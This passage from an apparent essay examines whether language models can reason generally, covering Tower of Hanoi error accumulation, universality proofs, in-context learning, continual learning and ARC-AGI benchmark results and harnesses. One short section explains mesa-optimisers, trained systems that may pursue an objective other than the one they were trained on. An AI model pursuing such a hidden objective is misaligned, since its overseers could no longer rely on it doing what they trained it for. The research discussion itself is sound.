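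The objection about length is correct for very large puzzles, but it doesn't explain every failure. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a later Tower of Hanoi test in which no model ran out of space, so any mistakes had other causes.

One cause may be the accumulation of small errors. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right with a probability of 99.9 per cent, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each move:

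| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99.3% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

Accuracy collapses between seven and twelve discs, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports evidence of a similar effect in real models. The experimenters asked models for the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle and labelled the discs in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. They found the same collapse as the Apple researchers, and it fitted a formula for accumulating random errors. They took this as evidence that the models' reasoning had not broken down.

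Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine types of puzzle. They again found that accuracy was high on easy versions and dropped suddenly beyond some level of difficulty, often by more than 50 per cent. They had reasoned that accuracy would fall gradually if a model used a real algorithm and suddenly if it relied on rules of thumb. This is a poor test, because the table above shows that a model using the right algorithm with occasional slips can also collapse suddenly. Their other findings are harder to explain by occasional slips. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and a model that did better on one type of puzzle did not necessarily do better on others.

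AI companies have since released stronger models, so these results don't show how large a puzzle the best models of autumn 2026 can solve. They do suggest that a more capable model may still collapse, but on larger puzzles. To solve a 20-disc puzzle nine times out of ten, a model could make only about one error in every ten million moves.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes another way to get such reliability. Its system solved the puzzle with 20 discs without a mistake by splitting the task into very small pieces, giving each piece to separate copies of a model, and having the copies vote on the answer. Random slips rarely win a vote, so they didn't accumulate. This is strong evidence that models can carry out a long procedure with the right support, but people designed that support and divided up the task.

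### A language model as a universal machine

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro can act as a universal machine without any change to its weights. They used a Lag system, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, looks up a rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

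Researchers worked out a Lag system with 2,027 rules that simulates a small universal Turing machine, and listed the rules in a prompt for a language model. They then gave the model each of the 2,027 pairs of symbols covered by the rules and checked that it replied with the right symbols. With random sampling turned off, the model should give the same reply to a pair every time. A simple loop that shows the model two symbols of a string at a time and adds its reply to the string can therefore run any program.

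The loop also stores the string, which can become much longer than the model could read at once. This lets the demonstration avoid the problem of limited precision. The method is extremely slow. Moving one cell to the right takes 840 calls to the model when the simulated tape holds ten symbols, and almost a million when it holds 100.

In the same paper, Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a suitable 4-gram model is also universal if it runs in the same kind of loop. A 4-gram model, a type of language model much older than neural networks, chooses the next symbol by looking up the previous three in a table. A lookup table with a few thousand entries can therefore do what Gemini did in their experiment, which makes the experiment much less important philosophically. They also conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly universal before any training, and that training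 only makes its behaviour understandable to people.

Proving that a system is universal therefore does very little to show whether it has general intelligence. In this experiment the researchers supplied all 2,027 rules, whereas a system with general intelligence would have to come up with suitable programs itself. Deutsch can accept every theorem in this section and still deny that language models have explanatory universality, just as he can deny it of a laptop. But if a computer can run the program for general intelligence, a transformer with enough memory and a loop around it can run it too, though perhaps very slowly.

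### Models that write and run programs

In practice, engineers give language models outside help that is much more efficient than a Lag system. Qiao and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed precision becomes Turing complete when it has an external memory and a few simple tools. They also tested a version of this on three fairly small models, using arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. They compared having the model work out the whole answer in a single response with having it choose and calculate one operation at a time, while a program that did no arithmetic wrote each result back into the expression. The step-by-step method raised accuracy by between 18 and 35 percentage points on expressions with 30 operations. On short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each extra step was another chance to make a mistake.

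Networks can also learn to use an external memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained to use such a memory solved logical problems with up to 1,000 parts, far more than in their training examples. They generalised less well on the Tower of Hanoi, where the length of the answer grows exponentially.

A model that can write and run code doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. The recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi fits in a few lines of code. If a model needs 50 tokens to write those lines and has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each one right, its program will be correct about 95 per cent of the time. A computer can then use the correct program to list all the moves for 20 discs without error. Parity is even simpler, since a program can count the 1s and check whether the total is even. For problems like these, the whole system isn't limited to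 the methods that training puts into the network's weights.

If the question is what the network itself computes, it is fair to credit the computer with the million moves. But Deutsch counts what people can do with pencil, paper and computers as part of what people can do, and he would need a reason to treat a language model differently.

Code execution doesn't show that a model can find a program nobody has written before. Many textbooks contain solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, and a model may simply reproduce one. Testing for that ability requires problems whose solutions are not in the training data.

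## Evolution and networks that learn how to learn

Step 4 of the argument for the difference claim is that optimising a given objective cannot produce a generally intelligent program. Natural selection looks like a counterexample. It favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, yet it produced people, who can study prime numbers, take vows of celibacy and use contraception.

A defender of step 4 could reply that natural selection has no given objective. Nobody chose reproduction as a target, and the traits that help an animal reproduce change with its food, rivals and climate. But as Turing saw, selection and training both tend to keep changes that do better by some standard.

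One could also narrow step 4 to objectives that somebody writes down in advance. Evolution doesn't refute that version, but anyone defending it has to explain why writing the objective down matters, since evolution's objective, "leave offspring", describes creative thought no better than "predict the next word" does.

Human evolution shows that natural selection can produce general intelligence. It is weak evidence about how likely that outcome was, because we could only observe a history in which it happened. It is even weaker evidence about gradient descent on text. Natural selection acted on whole animals over hundreds of millions of years, in a world where mistakes could kill them, and it changed how brains grow and learn rather than what any one animal knew. Any of these differences could have been essential to producing general intelligence.

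### Deutsch on the origin of thinking

Deutsch agrees that human thought evolved, and calls this the only known case of thought arising. He rejects the usual explanation that our ancestors benefited from being able to innovate. If they had used thinking to innovate, he argues, each innovation would have created opportunities for others, and progress would have been fast. Instead, almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years, and in a typical generation nobody lived to benefit from any progress.

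He concludes that selection favoured people who could preserve cultural knowledge, such as how to make clothes and campfires. Copying a complicated new behaviour requires guessing what each part is for, so good imitators had to be able to create explanations. Early cultures then trained this creativity out of their children, who grew up able to pass on the culture but not to imagine changing it.

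The argument from stasis is not conclusive. Small, scattered groups might have lost inventions about as fast as they made them, in which case innovators could have benefited without starting a chain of progress. Deutsch accepts that larger populations progress faster but thinks population size has never been the biggest factor.

If Deutsch is right, however, his history creates a problem for step 4. It implies that general intelligence arose as a by-product of pressure to imitate, and training a language model to predict human text also puts it under pressure to imitate. Deutsch can answer that imitation doesn't always require understanding. Apes use inborn tricks to copy some behaviours without understanding them, though this works only for simple behaviours. A language model might likewise predict text using a great many tricks, much as some models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics.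 The dispute is then about whether such tricks are enough to predict text well, and knowing that a model was trained to predict text doesn't settle it.

### Optimisers that produce optimisers

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for this relationship in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A base optimiser, usually gradient descent, searches for a program that does well on a base objective. Sometimes the program it finds is itself an optimiser, which searches among possible outputs for those that do well by its own standard. They call such a program a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and its standard the mesa-objective.

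In these terms, natural selection is a base optimiser and reproduction is its base objective. A person comparing routes up a mountain is a mesa-optimiser whose mesa-objective is to reach the top. The two objectives can differ, which is why Hubinger and colleagues worried about the safety of trained systems.

The distinction also weakens the comparison between trained networks and chess engines. If a trained network is a mesa-optimiser, engineers could train for one objective and get a system that pursues another.

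This falls short of what Deutsch wants, since a mesa-objective could be as rigid as a chess engine's goal. Many learned programs are not optimisers. The network that multiplies by five, for example, doesn't compare possible answers.

### The size of the inherited program

DNA is a text in an alphabet of four letters, so it takes two bits to specify each one. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which counts as one letter:

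3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

The human genome holds 750 megabytes of information. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Recording one bit per synapse would take nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome therefore can't list the connections in an adult brain, so it has to contain rules for growing a brain and changing it through experience.

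The inherited program could be much smaller than 750 megabytes, because much of our DNA has nothing to do with the brain. But DNA does nothing without a living cell to read it. As with Solomonoff's programs, the length depends on the machine that runs the program, which here is a fertilised egg and is itself very complex.

The calculation also puts no limit on what people learn. Someone who took in only 1,000 bits a second while awake would receive about 50 gigabytes by age twenty, or 70 times the size of the genome.

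The counterpart of the genome in a large language model is the code that sets up the network and trains it, which is far smaller than the genome's 750 megabytes. The model's two terabytes of weights are more like the adult brain, because they contain the results of learning. So the fact that the genome is much smaller than the weights doesn't show that general intelligence must be a much shorter program. The size of the genome suggests that people inherit a compact way of learning and acquire most of the rest, and deep learning has the same general form.

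### Learning from examples in the prompt

The learned program can also include a way of learning. For example, a language model shown the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 can answer that 5 should become 15, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues studied it under controlled conditions by training transformers from scratch only on problems of this kind. Each input was a list of 20 random numbers. A hidden rule multiplied each number by its own weight and added up the results. The transformer saw several inputs with their answers and had to predict the answer for a new input. Each problem had a new set of 20 random weights, so remembering old answers was useless.

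The best possible method for this task is least squares, which finds the weights that fit the examples most closely. The trained transformers did about as well on rules they had never seen. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this as learning a learning algorithm, because ordinary training on many random problems produces a network that takes in a small dataset and makes predictions from it.

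How the network does this is less clear. Akyürek and colleagues showed in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) that a transformer's basic operations are enough to carry out gradient descent on such problems. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) that trained transformers actually do so, with each layer performing one step.

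A problem with a single hidden weight, *w*, shows how a layer could do it. The examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the new input is 3, so the right answer is 9. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from *w* = 0, finds a slope of −30. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 1.5 and the prediction for 3 is 4.5. There is another way to get the same number:

0.1 × (3 × 1 × 3 + 6 × 2 × 3) = 4.5

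Inside the brackets, each example's answer is multiplied by that example's input and by the new input. This gives a weighted sum of the answers with weights that depend on the new input, which is the kind of sum attention calculates. The layer has taken a step of gradient descent without changing its own weights or storing *w* anywhere. A second layer can do the same with the remaining errors, raising the prediction to 6.75, and a third can raise it to 7.875.

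Von Oswald and colleagues reported strong evidence that attention-only transformers learn this construction when trained on simple regression problems, and that deeper transformers learn an accelerated version. But the construction uses a simplified form of attention, and nobody has established that large language models learn from ordinary prompts in this way.

Fu and colleagues disagree even for regression, arguing in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses both the slope and how quickly it changes. In the example, the slope changes by 10 for each unit of *w*, so dividing 30 by 10 gives the right weight, 3, in one step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes an intermediate method, in which the network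 adjusts the steps of gradient descent to suit the data.

These papers differ on which learning method the networks use, but in every account, training has produced a program that learns. The method is still narrow. Garg's transformers learned to fit rules from a family the researchers had chosen, and fitting 20 weights is a much simpler task than inventing a theory.

In-context learning in language models covers much more, but some researchers hesitate to call it learning. de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that it is learning in a mathematical sense. He adds that models rely on the examples and what they already know, and don't explicitly encode what they observe in the prompt.

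### A learning rule found by search

In-context learning emerges from training on prediction, but researchers can also search for a learning rule deliberately. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) described a search for an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict. The search produced an alternative to value functions, the estimates of future reward that most hand-designed methods depend on.

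Five years later, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reported using a search to find a learning rule that outperformed those designed by people. They had many agents play video games. Each agent chose actions and also made predictions whose meaning the researchers had not specified. A second network determined how each agent adjusted its actions and predictions, and the search changed this network so that the agents earned more reward. The resulting rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading methods on tests not used in the search.

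Optimisation can therefore design better learning methods than human experts have, at least for games with a score. The use of scored games would not impress Deutsch, because he thinks rewards are the wrong way to educate an AGI. People also supplied the games, the rewards and the general form of the rule. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that an optimiser can find answers but can't find better methods of finding them.

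### Steven Byrnes's case for a missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, believes that language models lack the learning algorithm that makes people intelligent. In 2025 he based his case on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the cortex starts out more or less random and runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere.

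He argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome. He argues that it must also be powerful, because people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the design of their brains. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do. Byrnes says that if one of these theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that does science and runs companies, but existing simulations are toys. He concludes that an important learning algorithm is still undiscovered, and guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train it to human level.

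He gives language as an example. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created a sign language of their own, whereas a language model trained on no language would never produce any. One reader responded with a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, who trained a group of networks together in a simulated world without any human language. The networks developed symbols with recognisable meanings. The result was much simpler than a sign language, but it suggests that the children's advantage may come partly from having other people to talk to.

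Other readers doubted that the cortex works so differently. It may build a predictive model of the world, roughly as a transformer does, while other parts of the brain supply what transformers lack. Neurons might also run a familiar algorithm in a form nobody has recognised. One reader objected to the estimate that a single graphics card would be enough, because storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes. Byrnes bases his estimate on what he thinks the brain computes, which could be much less than the number of synapses suggests, but nobody can check the estimate without knowing the algorithm.

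The argument from the genome also doesn't distinguish the brain from deep learning, since gradient descent is a compact learning algorithm too. To distinguish them, Byrnes needs to identify an ability that people have and language models can't acquire.

Steven Byrnes no longer says that language models will plateau. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, he explained that chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He claims that language models will never match the brain in some respects, however much they improve in others. His most specific example is learning that continues throughout life.

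Byrnes and Deutsch both expect an undiscovered program, but they expect different things from it. Byrnes thinks that human learning is a type of reinforcement learning, and that someone will eventually write a version that uses gradient descent or a similar method of updating weights. If he is right, language models are the wrong kind of program, but step 4 is false.

### Learning that continues after training

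Byrnes made his argument about lifelong learning in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He imagines a transformer watching another network learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch, steadily improving as its weights change over a million rounds. The transformer learns to predict the other network's moves, and then engineers freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer might imitate a player at a particular stage, but couldn't keep improving as the other network did, because it would have to reproduce millions of updates in its temporary activity. Solomonoff's ideal predictor wouldn't have this problem, because the learning network is one of the programs on its list.

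One reader cited a study in which a transformer trained on another agent's learning history seemed to improve faster than the agent had. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take 20 attempts to defeat an enemy in a video game and then defeating it himself in two. That would show that he had learned how to defeat the enemy, not how to learn. He suggested that a better test would be to stop the recording before the friend becomes good at the game and see whether the imitator still improves. The reader agreed that the study's graph didn't settle the matter.

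Byrnes also proposes training a language model on text with no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Every sentence in the books connects one unfamiliar concept to another, and eigenvectors, for example, make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication. Each time the model produces a token, it has to work through this whole chain of concepts in a fixed number of layers. A student, by contrast, would change her brain over several weeks until the sentences became easy to read.

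One reply is that the model can write notes, which its earliest layers read at the start of the next pass. Byrnes answers that the notes only make the textbook longer, and the model still has to understand them in a single pass. Another reader thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. This would be clumsy, but humans also made progress in linear algebra clumsily.

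Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps remove the limit on how long a chain of calculations can be, so Byrnes can't rely on that limit alone. He accepts that a language model could use its notes to imitate any Turing machine, but says it could do so without understanding what the machine was doing. His argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that no notes could make a deep new concept usable in one pass. That may be true, but he presents it as a prediction, and nobody had tested it when he wrote.

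The line between prompting a model and changing its weights may also be less sharp than he assumes. Dherin, Munn and colleagues argue in *Learning without training* (2025) that the material in a prompt affects part of a transformer much as a small, temporary update to its weights would.

Engineers can also update the actual weights. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network knew. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main practical drawback of updating a released model is that its safety reviews and test results apply to the old weights.

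*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions improved its financial answers by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trained the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version.

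That method had trouble with a different task, replacing facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Reinforcement learning did this best, though it was sensitive to errors in the rewards. No single method was good at both keeping old knowledge and revising it, which people do, though imperfectly.

Learning a fact is also different from being able to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching models one fact after another. Models that had seen a new fact in varied examples were better at using it to answer unfamiliar questions than models that had seen the same wording repeatedly. Some facts that a model seemed to have forgotten still affected the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

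Combining prompts with weight updates may work better than either alone. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, puts details of the current task in the prompt and lets the weights change more slowly. It reports that this method learned from as little as a third of the data that reinforcement learning alone needed, with less forgetting.

These results are evidence against the idea that a trained network can't keep learning, but they don't test Byrnes's main claim. The models acquired facts and skills that people already had, whereas he doubts that language models could invent a new field and then build on it for years. Opinions differ widely on how close models are to doing this. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* compares current models to people with amnesia who can't form new memories, and suggests that methods for updating weights may be closer to solving the problem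 than most people assume. *When Memories Get Good* instead expects progress from rewarding models for writing short notes that they can use later, though its author had not tested the idea.

A reader of the interview with Byrnes suggested that a single model doesn't need to learn for a lifetime. A million copies could each gather a week of experience, and engineers could train the next model on the results, much as human knowledge has grown from one generation to the next. Byrnes replied that this amounts to a model training on its own output, and that the model would gradually become more confident of its mistakes.

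He is right that output alone contains no new information about the world. If engineers train a model on an unlimited supply of text sampled from its own probabilities, it won't change, because it already predicts that text as well as possible. Another reader pointed out that the copies could do experiments, consult people and keep only the results that passed a check. In mathematics, software can check a proof. Byrnes objects that people invented mathematics without such software, which is true, but they had other mathematicians to find their mistakes.

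## The ARC-AGI puzzles

Working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples is a much smaller feat than inventing a new field. Chollet designed a set of puzzles to test this ability and published it with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Every puzzle has its own rule, so he thought a solver might work by finding a new program for each one. He also wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to make progress on the puzzles. Systems built on trained networks have since solved nearly all of them and done well on two harder versions, but people disagree about what this shows.

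### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at a task known in advance, because engineers can raise that skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. He imagined a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. It could play very well and still be useless at anything else. He thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were much like this, though he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might later do better.

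In his definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. For a single task, the formula has this general form:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is roughly the share of the solution that neither supplies. The full formula averages this quantity over many tasks and gives more weight to the tasks people value.

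Suppose the shortest program for a task is 100 bits long, and a novice and an expert both learn to do the task perfectly. The novice starts with 10 relevant bits, gets 30 from the examples and supplies the other 60, for a score of 60/(10 + 30), or 1.5. The expert starts with 70, gets 10 and supplies 20, for a score of 20/(70 + 10), or 0.25. They end up equally skilled, but by this measure the novice is six times as intelligent. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that this efficiency captures everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence.

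Chollet calls the learner an "intelligent system" and the program it produces for a task a "skill program". When engineers train a network to play one game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is only a skill program. A language model that learns a rule from examples in its prompt doesn't fit this description, because the trained network is itself the learner.

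Chollet is interested in program search, but he doesn't share Deutsch's view of general intelligence. He writes that it is "not a binary property", and compares the human mind to the human body, which can climb Everest and play basketball but can't survive in most of the universe. He also says that building an intelligent system could be an optimisation problem, with an approximation of his formula as the objective, so he doesn't accept the premise that optimisation cannot produce the right kind of program.

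### A puzzle with two examples

In this small puzzle, each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the background:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
0 2 0     0 0 0     3 0 0     0 0 0     5 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0     0 0 4  →  0 0 0     6 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     3 0 4     0 0 7     ? ? ?
```

After Example 1, a solver might think that the grid turns upside down, that everything moves down two rows, or that coloured cells fall to the floor. Example 2 leaves only the last of these. Turning the grid upside down would leave the 4 where it is, and moving everything down two rows would push it off the grid. If the cells fall, the 5 lands on top of the 6, and the 7 is already on the floor:

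```
0 0 0
5 0 0
6 0 7
```

Another rule fits both examples: copy the topmost colour in each column to the bottom row and erase everything else. In the test, this rule would put the 5 in the bottom row and make the 6 disappear. The examples aren't enough to choose between the two rules, but people expect objects not to vanish. Chollet tried to make his puzzles depend only on expectations of this kind about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which psychologists call Core Knowledge. He did not expect the simplest program that fits the examples to be reliably right, so a solver needs suitable assumptions as well as a way to search for programs.

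Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and about three examples on average. The solver has to choose the size of the output grid and get every cell right.

### Writing a program or predicting the grid

One way to solve such puzzles is to write a library of operations, such as "turn upside down" and "let everything fall", and have a computer try combinations until one reproduces all the examples. The search soon takes a lot of computing, because 100 operations can form 100 million sequences of four. A search of this type won the first public competition in 2020 by solving about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, this remained the dominant approach for three more years.

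A network can instead read the examples and the test input and predict the output cell by cell, without stating a rule. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared this approach with writing a program. They started with 100 Python programs written by people, each of which solved one puzzle and could generate new grids for it. Language models recombined these into 100,000 new puzzles with solutions. Li and colleagues then trained two copies of the same language model on these puzzles, one to write a program for each puzzle and the other to predict the output directly.

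The researchers tested both systems on 400 public puzzles, with two attempts at each. The program writer, which could propose 2,048 programs per puzzle, solved 18.78 per cent, and the direct predictor solved 15.25 per cent. Each solved mostly puzzles that the other missed, even when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. The program writer did better on puzzles that required exact calculations or combining several ideas, while the direct predictor did better on fuzzier visual patterns. A combined system, which used the direct prediction only when no program fitted the examples, solved 26.50 per cent.

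An advantage of a program is that a computer can check it against the examples. Even so, about 9 per cent of the programs that fitted all the examples gave a wrong answer, as the erasing rule does in the puzzle above.

Competitors found the same thing. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries using either approach alone scored around 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and that all the top entries combined the two. Search without any neural network has also improved. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a 2026 program that solves 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won the previous year's competition, it scored 31.53 per cent on the competition's own puzzles.

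The success of direct prediction counts against the idea that a solver has to write a new program for every task. The predictor's weights still define some procedure, but the scores don't show whether that procedure applies a single hidden rule to each puzzle or many rules of thumb.

### Learning during the test

A system can also keep adjusting its weights during the test. For the falling puzzle, it could recolour and mirror the two examples to make hundreds of similar ones, train on them briefly, and then predict the answer. This technique, called test-time training, raised the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5 per cent in 2024. A team from the chip maker NVIDIA used it to win the 2025 competition, scoring 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize put the cost at 20 cents a puzzle.

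The network can be very small. The Tiny Recursive Model of 2025 has about seven million weights and revises its answer repeatedly. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports matching that model's score with a small transformer that started from random weights and learned only from ARC puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card and also used the test puzzles, without their answers. The transformer solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

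If that result holds up, gradient descent can find rules for unfamiliar puzzles from very little data, without any text from the internet. But Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so the network had to recombine familiar concepts rather than form new ones.

Reasoning models work on the puzzles in text, writing down guesses about the rule and checking them against the examples before they answer. *ARC-AGI-3* credits this with the first real progress by large language models, which had previously done badly on ARC-AGI-1 however large they were. Developers can add a refinement loop, which tests a proposed solution and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Poetiq's system of this kind scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's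 Opus 4.5 alone. Johan Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes another system, which searches for solutions and then judges whole traces of reasoning.

The contributions of search and the networks to these gains are hard to separate, though some people credit search alone. In a refinement loop, the trained network proposes the candidates, and the search would be impractically slow without good proposals.

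### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and uses the same kind of grid, but its rules often involve several steps. People take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's main ranking uses 120 unpublished puzzles and allows two attempts at each. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent on this test in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026. These scores are not comparable with those from the competition, because entrants may spend only $50 on computing for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

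Staff at the ARC Prize Foundation are wary of such gains because they believe that AI companies' models have overfitted both sets of puzzles, perhaps by accident. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, so a model with that much practice may have little new to work out. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, yet the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC's colour code.

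This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score came from practice. Checking whether a model that solves a puzzle can apply the same rule to new cases could tell us more. A model that understands the falling puzzle should also be able to solve it on a grid of ten rows, or say what happens when three cells share a column. *PotARCin* (2026) uses this approach to test whether models that score well on ARC-AGI-1 have learned each rule as a reusable skill.

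### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win, so the player has to find out by experiment. To make practice less useful, the designers made the hidden games quite different from the public ones. When they checked new games, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs. This check applies the link between short programs and shared structure in Solomonoff's theory.

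The score depends on how many actions the system takes. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it earns (10/20)², or 25 per cent of the credit. Later levels count for more, in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 5 for a game with five levels. A system that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as the human baseline, earns 6/15, or 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions on each, it earns only 10 per cent, even though it has completed three of the five levels.

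The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which was the designers' condition for keeping it. An average person would not necessarily finish every game.

The results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a game and manages its memory. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features from the model's own developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. These are the main scores on hidden puzzles and games:

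| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3, at release (rescored in April) | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3, official leaderboard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

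### How much the harness explains

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best score on the Standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled Sol's scores.

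The harness can't explain everything, because Astra scored eight times as high as Sol when both used the Standard harness. What a harness supplies also matters. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games. One of these raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another, which suggests that the harness contained a strategy suited to particular games. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, supplies memory, according to ARC Prize. Human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that has to rely on its notes is at a disadvantage.

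However, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory among the abilities that the games would require. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and now reports both scores. Strands Agents, a vendor of software for running models, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95 per cent with the vendor's own harness. ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, which shows how little a high score on those games alone can mean.

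### What Astra did in the games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions. But Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost about $475 for each of the 55 games, while human testers were paid roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

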